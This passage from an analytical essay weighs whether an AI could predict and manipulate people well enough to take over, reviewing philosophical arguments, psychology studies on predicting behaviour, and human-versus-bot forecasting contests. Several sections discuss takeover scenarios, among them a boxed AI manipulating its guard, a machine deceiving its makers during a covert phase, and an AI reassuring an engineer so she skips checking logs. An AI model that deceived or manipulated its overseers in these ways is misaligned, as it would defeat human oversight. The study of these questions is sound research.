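They also argue that an AI trying to make itself ever more intelligent would at first need human help, so it would have to communicate persuasively. They think only a human-level AI could achieve goals this complicated, which would make a runaway AI impossible too.

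The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the book, lists seven features of complex systems as Landgrebe and Smith understand them. They include chaos, parts and boundaries that change over time, and a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. The weather and the stock market are complex in this sense, and Landgrebe and Smith say the brain is too.

At Hanania's party, the number of possible groups of guests grows much faster than the number of pairs. A party of n guests can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more.

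| Guests | Pairs | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 57 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

A system can still be predictable when its parts could form a huge number of groups. The molecules in a litre of air could form vastly more groups than the guests at any party, but temperature and pressure describe the air well enough for most purposes. Someone forecasting how the party will go can likewise ignore most of the million groups, because most will never do anything together.

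In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects to the word "impossible". He compares the claim with the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility of that kind, but they offer no comparable proof.

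Rapaport thinks they show only that nobody yet knows how to model complex systems completely. They argue that the necessary advance would have to go beyond the invention of calculus, and they cite Feynman and Heisenberg as having thought it impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He also points out that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic and denies that such systems are incomprehensible.

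Rapaport's second objection matters more for predicting people. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine meant to replace humans in complex tasks. But people don't make exact predictions either. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while Rapaport thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

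Simon makes the same point as a dilemma. People face hurricanes and stock market crashes with rough models that are often wrong. If that counts as coping, a machine can cope the same way. If it doesn't, Landgrebe and Smith have set a standard that no intelligent being meets.

Simon also questions whether the brain's complexity makes human-level AI impossible. He says it is debatable how much chaos a healthy brain contains. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even if nobody can predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, engineers might be able to build a mind as intelligent as a particular person's even if they couldn't copy that person's mind.

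Manipulation can likewise work with a model of people in general, as the fraudulent emails do.

The book's first edition, as Rapaport quotes it, says it is "impossible to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. That edition came out in the same week as ChatGPT, according to a description of the second edition. The claim now looks wrong, because language models converse fluently on almost any subject and learned to do so from text, without an exact model of anybody's brain. The second edition, by Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument. They could reply that fluent conversation isn't human-level intelligence, but for a machine that needs people's help at the start, conversing fluently matters more than meeting their definition of intelligence.

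### Does skill matter less over long horizons?

Barak and Edelman argue, more modestly, that being clever helps less the further ahead one has to look. They picture a forecast's error rising with its horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb, so a sophisticated model's large advantage over the rule at short range nearly disappears at long range. Weather forecasts behave like this, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts do too. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that no method can answer, and to concentrate on the ones in between.

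They use this to redescribe the contest between people and AI. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world, requires plans that span years and involve many other agents. By the time an AI pursued long-term goals, people would have AI tools for short-term ones, so the fair comparison is between that AI and people with those tools.

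Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineering, so the all-AI firm's advantage would have to come from strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help least. They conclude that an AI chief executive would have a small advantage, if any.

The comparison leaves out speed, since the human executive has to read the advice before acting on it. The distinction between short-term and long-term work is also blurry. A reader of the essay cited the Poincaré conjecture, for which Richard Hamilton outlined a possible route to a proof before it was obvious that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. Barak and Edelman class scientific work as short-term, but this proof depended on a long-term plan.

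The Swedish army test scores they cite are for men only and cover several occupations besides chief executives and doctors. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) compiled them for *Who Becomes a Politician?*, a study of the people who enter Swedish politics.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
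| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, about one man in five scores higher than the average CEO of a large company. Samuli Knüpfer of BI Norwegian Business School says in Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* that a large company often has more than a hundred employees who score higher than its CEO on the qualities people associate with managers.

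The table's evidence is mixed. Among chief executives, those who run larger companies score higher, even though their work presumably involves more people and longer plans. The figures also describe who gets a job, not necessarily who would do it best. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence. If few people have a lot of both, executives will score lower than doctors even if more intelligence would make them better at the work. Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that companies, given how much they already pay chief executives, could do better by hiring cleverer ones.

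These averages, all between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, can't show what a machine outside the human range could do. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) offers some evidence from nearer the top of that range, from a long-running study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Within the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter had earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. Among people with roughly one-in-10,000 ability, 19% had.

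So extra intelligence keeps helping with invention well above an IQ of 120, where Hanania expects it to stop adding much to political judgement. Barak and Edelman could accept this, since technical work is where they expect intelligence to help. Heninger and Johnson seem right that Barak and Edelman's essay gives a reason to expect a machine's advantage in strategy to be smaller than one might think, but doesn't show that the advantage would be close to zero.

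### Expertise without a master plan

Sotala mainly asks how far the limits of prediction would restrict an AI. He quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead one predicts, until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are already near them.

He starts from research on human experts. An experienced firefighter recognises a familiar kind of fire and knows at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, the firefighter runs a mental simulation, for example to check whether a rescue harness would injure the person wearing it. People develop this skill only where there are stable regularities to learn and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, but intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right.

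Long-range political forecasting is among the hardest kinds of prediction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, ask what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters reliable signs to look for. Sotala thinks an AI might make some human affairs more predictable in the same way. He notes that the best entrants in one large forecasting tournament were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. In a strongly chaotic system, predicting three times as far ahead would require enormously more precise data, and the best entrants had no such advantage. The others must therefore have been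 well short of whatever limit exists on prediction.

According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually handle about three causal factors and six steps. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He was broadly right, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants, a factor he could have added to his next model. Sotala argues that a machine could run simulations with far more factors and correct them in the same way. It could also practise on the huge record of human interaction online, though it would learn less from that record about how people react to a machine they have reason to distrust.

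Sotala agrees with the sceptics that no AI could make a single plan for every contingency. But good players win a game by responding better than their opponents as the position changes, not by working out every move in advance, and he thinks an AI could do this faster than people can. He concludes that the limits of prediction set no meaningful upper bound on AI in practice, and that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. His claim about timing is weakly supported, since it rests mainly on his failure to find a minimum time that an AI would need.

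### What unpredictability rules out

Heninger and Johnson describe a story they have heard about powerful AI. A machine confined to a box says something to the person guarding it, who then speaks to someone else in a slightly different tone. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. They call the story ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic. They add that few people's worries about AI depend on plans like this.

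A plan with many steps can also fail without chaos. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of working, independently of the rest, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. If the planner can notice each failure and try that step once more, the chance rises to about 82%, even though the planner is no better at prediction.

A planner can also make its surroundings easier to predict. Heninger and Johnson suggest that any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce chaos. They compare this to planned forests and cities, which tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. If so, predictability would be an instrumental goal for a paperclip maximiser, which might pursue it by limiting people's choices instead of understanding people better.

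However, a machine does not always get a second attempt. In the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario, if a machine failed to deceive its makers, they might switch it off before it could try again. People's unpredictability therefore gives the most protection while a machine is weak and closely watched, and less once it can survive its mistakes.

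## Experiments on predicting what individuals and groups will do

Even if rules of thumb are the best model of a person that anyone can have, as Heninger and Johnson suspect, some are better than others. Psychologists have compared people's predictions of one another with those of formulas since at least the 1950s, and more recently with those of language models. The formulas and models are often more accurate, but much depends on whether they are compared with a stranger who has read the same file, a friend, a trained professional, or the person whose behaviour is being predicted.

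The kind of prediction matters too. A charity sending a letter asking for money may want to predict an average (what share of recipients will give), an individual's behaviour (whether Mrs Jones will give), or the effect of an intervention (how much adding a photograph would increase donations).

### Formulas against professionals

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions about people with predictions from statistical formulas. One such prediction was whether a prisoner on parole would stay out of jail. Both methods used the same information about each person. The professionals weighed it in their heads, which Meehl called clinical prediction, while the formulas typically gave each item a numerical weight and added up the results. The professionals did not predict more accurately than the formulas in any of the studies.

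Even very crude formulas can predict better than people, as Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants to its graduate psychology programme, and teachers later rated how well the students had done. Dawes predicted the later ratings from three facts about each student: an entrance test score, undergraduate grades, and how selective the student's previous college was. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

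| Predictor | Correlation with teachers' later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's average rating | 0.19 |
| Three facts, with weights fitted to past students | 0.38 |
| Three facts, weighted equally | 0.48 |

The equal-weight formula accounted for about 23% of the variation in the later ratings, and the committee for about 4%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

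Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded certain features, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did predict survival. In another study, at the University of Illinois, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's predictions of students' grades, and every formula predicted the grades better than its judge had. Dawes and others think this happens because the formula applies the judge's policy more consistently than the judge does.

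Later reviews found a smaller advantage than these examples suggest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of them. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

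Hanania's second claim, that no machine could model people better than people do, is therefore false for some narrow tasks, and was already false in 1954. But people had to decide what to measure, and the formulas often predicted poorly in absolute terms.

### Friends, spouses and a person's own answers

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, 2015) compared a linear model with people who knew the subject personally, a harder test than comparing it with professionals who had only read a file. The data came from 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model estimated each user's scores from the pages they had "liked", while friends of some users filled in a short questionnaire about them. The model's estimates correlated 0.56 with the users' own scores, and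 the friends' judgements correlated 0.49. The model needed about 10 likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse.

These correlations measure agreement with people's own answers to a questionnaire. The model had learned from thousands of other users how likes correlate with questionnaire scores, which no friend could do. A spouse also knows many things the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as what their partner does after losing an argument.

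Another standard is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later. For someone who repeated 80% of their answers, that would mean the model got 68% of the answers right.

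Other attempts to build such "digital twins" have done worse. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, using twins built from extensive earlier data about each participant. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. The different measures help explain the gap between the two results. A model can get many survey answers right by giving the most common answer, but this does not improve its correlation across individuals, which depends on telling them apart.

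Short descriptions of people seem to help even less. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, added information about each participant to transcripts of psychology experiments, including age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. This barely changed how well language models predicted the participant's responses. The largest benefit was 0.02 standard deviations, and even 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

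### Models trained to predict behaviour

Training a model on behaviour works better than describing people to it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and other researchers presented Centaur, which they built by training an open language model on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for the task.

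Centaur's makers also proposed that it could simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim attracted "pointed methodological critiques". In one of them, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well, but report that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it generates choices itself.

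This is possible because, in the prediction test, Centaur is given the real person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. If someone has picked the left-hand option nine times in a row, "left" is a good guess for the tenth, whatever the reason. A simulated participant's choices are based only on its own earlier ones, so its mistakes can accumulate. The prediction test may be more relevant to a manipulator, which could also watch what a person does and update its predictions. Binz and colleagues later found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside Centaur's training data, so the model has learned more than repetition.

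*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Chiron, a newer model that predicts more than laboratory choices. It was trained on questionnaires, essays, online posts and published experiments. In each of 4,767 test cases, Chiron received part of what a person had answered or written and had to predict something withheld. Averaged over 29 areas, it was right 50.4% of the time. Three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 28.4%" relative improvement compares Chiron with the weakest of these three. Its improvement over the strongest is about 21%.

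Chiron's lead was smaller on four questionnaires left out of its training for individual prediction. It scored 39.1% on these, while the other models, including the one it was built from, scored 31.2% to 37.0%.

Ye and colleagues compare Chiron with other models rather than with people, so these figures can't show whether it predicts people better than their friends do. Most of the 29 areas also consist of questionnaires. Somebody who says they enjoy parties will probably also say they start conversations, and a model can learn this without being able to predict what they would do at a party.

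### Life outcomes, and what a model's knowledge is worth

Predicting what will happen in someone's life is much harder than predicting their next questionnaire answer. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported that the best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

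Some of the remaining error must be irreducible, because a family's eviction can depend on an illness or a lost job that comes after the last survey. Data on more families might have reduced the rest. The challenge predates modern language models, but they would lack the same data, as would a human expert. The result shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can plan around a particular person, but it is little evidence on whether a machine could predict that person better than people can.

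General knowledge about people can also be worth very different amounts from one question to another. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure it in units of data. They describe a real survey respondent to a language model, for instance a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee with one child, and ask whether he owns his home. They then train an ordinary machine-learning method on the records of N other respondents and increase N until it predicts at least as well as the language model. This gives the model's equivalent sample size:

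N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM)

Here e(N) is the method's expected error after training on N records, and e(LLM) is the language model's error. N* was about 600 for home ownership. It was about 20 for hourly wages, so a researcher who had asked 20 people about their wages would not need the language model.

The result depends on the language model, the wording of the question and the method the model is compared with. Gao and colleagues generally expect a flexible method to predict better than the language model once the flexible method has enough data. An optimiser might therefore gain more from records about the people it deals with than from a better general understanding of human nature. People can also protect such records more easily than general knowledge, which a language model learns from ordinary text.

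### Forecasting the results of experiments

In a typical social-science experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different messages, offers or rules and compare what the groups do. Forecasting the result means predicting the effect of an intervention, which is closer to what a manipulator does than guessing a personality score is.

By 2024, language models could forecast the results of behavioural experiments as well as experts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models and 119 human experts to forecast the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

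*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a varied sample of Americans would answer under each condition, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from those answers. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and their correlation with the actual effects stayed high for studies that had not been public when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 did less well on 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but was still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts.

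Pooled forecasts are harder to beat than individual ones because individual errors partly cancel out. Whether a model outpredicts people can therefore depend on which it is compared with. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* compares how well people and models guess which questionnaire answers go together. The models beat most individual experts, but the experts' median guesses were better on most measures than those of general language models such as GPT-4o.

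*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports a harder test of models much newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Vivalt gave the models the published plans of economics trials and asked how large each effect would be, without letting them search the web. She tested each model only on trials whose results appeared after its training data ended, which left 862 forecasts from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that always predicts the average effect found in the other papers. If a programme raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the model's typical forecast would be about 0.05 or 0.15.

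The forecasts' ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should, and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict, so their width gave some indication of how uncertain each forecast was. But Vivalt's benchmarks are statistical, and don't show how well economists would have predicted the same trials.

Vivalt's results also suggest that progress on this task may be slowing, at least by her measure. On the same 21 papers, the mean squared error was 0.0299 for GPT-5.1, 0.0226 for Opus 4.6 and 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the remaining error is irreducible sampling noise, since a trial measures an effect only approximately. On the trials where she could subtract this noise, GPT-6 Astra's error was about 0.015.

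### Right direction, wrong distribution

Models that correctly predict the direction of an effect often get other things wrong, such as its size. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. Combined human and model forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so the human forecasts contained information that the model's forecasts lacked.

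Simulations exaggerate effects partly because simulated people are too alike. Researchers often calculate a standardised effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within the groups. Suppose a message raises people's average rating of a policy from 5.0 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standardised effect is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. If a simulation gets both averages right but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the standardised effect is 1.0, five times too large.

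Ye and colleagues found errors of this kind when they asked models to play the participants in 15 experiments. The three leading models missed the standardised effects by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average, with the worst missing by about three times as much as the other two. Chiron, which was trained on varied groups of simulated respondents, missed by 0.22 and got the direction right in 90.5% of comparisons. These models acted out each participant instead of stating a forecast as Vivalt's did, so the two sets of errors aren't comparable.

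Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found the same pattern with older models in nine experiments on business decisions. The models reproduced many human tendencies, such as sellers setting a higher minimum price in an auction when there are more bidders. But they did not reproduce the spread of people's answers, including the unusual ones. This could matter a great deal to a machine that is hiding a plan, because knowing how the average supplier reacts won't help it much if the plan fails when one supplier in fifty becomes suspicious.

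Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of effects either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) compares simulated and real responses to messages about climate change, and for some messages the simulation got even the direction of the effect wrong. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another test, in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments but did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries.

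Interactions matter because they include who responds to what. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate people discussing foreign policy, some in groups of equals and some advising a leader. The simulated and real effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. For example, describing a choice in terms of lives lost made both kinds of group more willing to take risks.

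Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict which people would respond more strongly, using 108 combinations of treatments and personal characteristics. Six of these showed a clear difference in the human data. The simulation reproduced none of the six and showed eleven differences that were not in the human data. GPT-4o is an old model, and the test was small, with only six differences to find. But the result agrees with the other evidence that language models are better at predicting how people behave in general than how one person differs from others.

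### When better models become less human-like

One might expect models to become better imitations of people as they improve. In some respects they have become worse.

People slow down when they read a word they didn't expect. Researchers can therefore test how well a language model represents readers by checking whether people slow down on the words to which it gives low probability. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also explained reading times better, but from around 2022 this reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that the newer models predict words much better than readers can.

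They give two reasons, both to do with memory. A model trained on 15 trillion words can easily predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace, which many readers could not. An English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12. A model also has access to every earlier word in a text, while a reader forgets some. The models have very little trouble with sentences that people find hard to read, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Models with less training data or a weaker memory fit human reading better.

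Binz and colleagues report a second reversal, in which training a language model to be a useful assistant usually made it worse at predicting people. A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models on almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, and measured the probability each model assigned to what people had done. Post-training worsened the fit in almost every comparison, by 0.14 standard deviations on average for reasoning models and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions.

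The base models improved with each generation, but the loss from post-training grew. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The losses were largest in tasks involving language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's errors and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

These effects are small, and neither finding shows that newer systems are worse at forecasting people. Both studies measure how closely a model's own next word or choice resembles a person's, just as one might compare Maia's chess moves with Stockfish's and find Maia's more human. A model that wouldn't fall for a trick may still predict that most people would. Vivalt asked for forecasts directly, and the newer post-trained models did at least as well as the older ones. Developers can also reverse the loss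 of resemblance through training, as Centaur shows. Still, the findings count against assuming that greater intelligence automatically brings a model of people, and an optimiser might have to keep or build one on purpose.

### Knowing what people believe, and using it

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". In a standard test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child watching has to say where Sally will look for it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave a range of such tests to models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but had trouble detecting social blunders. As Zhu and colleagues caution, passing these tests doesn't establish that a model reasons about minds as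 people do.

An optimiser needs to succeed more than it needs to resemble people, but in most of these tests the model only comments on a story. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Jared Moore and colleagues, 2025) had people and models try to change another party's choice, which required finding out what that party knew and wanted. People did 11% better than o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. When the researchers told the players what the other party wanted, o1-preview did better than people. It could plan around someone's preferences but often failed to ask about them.

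The result is weak evidence about current systems, because the model is more than two years old and training could instil a habit like asking questions. But it does show that a model can score well on predicting beliefs and still fail to use its predictions.

### What a manipulator would need to predict

To manipulate a crowd, a machine would need to predict average responses to interventions, the kind of prediction for which the evidence of machine ability is strongest. It often wouldn't need accurate effect sizes, because choosing the most effective of ten messages only requires ranking them correctly. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a harmful use of this kind by asking GPT-4 which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against Covid. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose among existing ones.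 Whether the best message would change many minds depends on how persuadable people are.

Manipulating one person is harder. It requires predicting how that person would respond to one message rather than another, and nobody can observe both responses at once. Researchers can test such predictions only on groups of similar people, as Zhu and colleagues did without success. Accurately predicting somebody's personality or next questionnaire answer isn't enough, since a manipulator could know that an engineer is conscientious without knowing whether a reassuring report would calm her or make her check the logs.

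A machine that worked with the same engineer for months would have advantages that these experiments mostly leave out. It could try something harmless, see how she reacted and adjust, getting the kind of quick feedback that human experts learn from. But the engineer would also be learning about the machine. If she were watching for deception, she would have reason to suspect that it was trying to predict her, unlike most people in the experiments, who had no reason to suspect that anyone was.

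## Forecasting contests between people and machines

In forecasting contests, entrants predict events in the world at large, such as whether a government will fall or how many cars Tesla will deliver, and the organisers score the predictions once the outcomes are known. Many of these outcomes depend on the decisions of large numbers of people, whereas psychology experiments test predictions about people in conditions that a researcher has set up. Hanania doubts that a machine could foresee the course of politics, and the contests therefore come closer than most experiments to testing his view.

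In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess, where machines far outperform people, is unusual. They think that in many other areas the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

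### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who says that something has a 70% chance of happening isn't wrong if it doesn't happen, so a fair score needs many forecasts. One common measure is the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

B = (f − o)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance to an election victory that happens and a 30% chance to a strike that doesn't. She scores 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Ben gives 50% both times and averages 0.25.

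The Brier score also gives irreducible error an exact meaning. If p is the event's true probability given the available information, a forecast of f has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster with that information can reduce the first term, while the second depends on skill. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and the best possible forecast, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that most of a trained person's error is in the first term. But p depends on the information, so a machine may also reduce the first term if it finds and uses more evidence than a person can.

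### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI "bots" with a team of ten professional forecasters in six seasons since 2024. A bot is a program, usually built on one or more commercial language models, that searches for news and produces a probability. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, and combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

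Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, the bots would score −20 on a yes-or-no question if they gave the actual outcome a 49% probability and the professionals gave it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
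|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the professionals were well ahead and the bots showed no sign of catching up. A year later the gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a lead for the professionals so small that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The change since spring could also easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from the two latest seasons whether the bots are still gaining or have levelled off.

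A small lead would be hard to detect. The spring season had 99 questions, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Narrowing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of that size.

Individually, the professionals still do better than the bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The comparison also depends heavily on which bots represent AI, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

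The type of question may matter too. In spring, the bot team led by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against giving these figures much weight, because the comparison included only 21 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In June 2025 the best bot came 25th, according to a news report quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). That summer a bot from Mantic, a London company, came eighth out of 549. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and a bot from another company, Preseen, came third.

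Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in early July 2026 that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning "this summer's" cup. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, the first time an AI had won it. This was the same cup, since the one Alexander described was already under way in July and the next one opened on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

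The result is some evidence that the forecasters underrated the bots, but it doesn't prove it, because something with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had already changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close.

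Mantic's system won, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent. The article's title calls the 676 people Mantic beat superforecasters, a term for people with an exceptional forecasting record, but anyone can enter the cup. Wilson pointed out in 2025 that most entrants were amateurs and that the contest had only 60 questions.

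Many entrants also answer few of those questions, so a rank among all entrants can look better than it is. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a simple bot that came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

Rankings can also change quickly. On 20 August Mantic was fifth, about 130 points behind the leader. A single cup is therefore weaker evidence than the contests with the professionals, where both sides answer the same questions and the organisers compare whole teams.

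### Superforecasters and market prices

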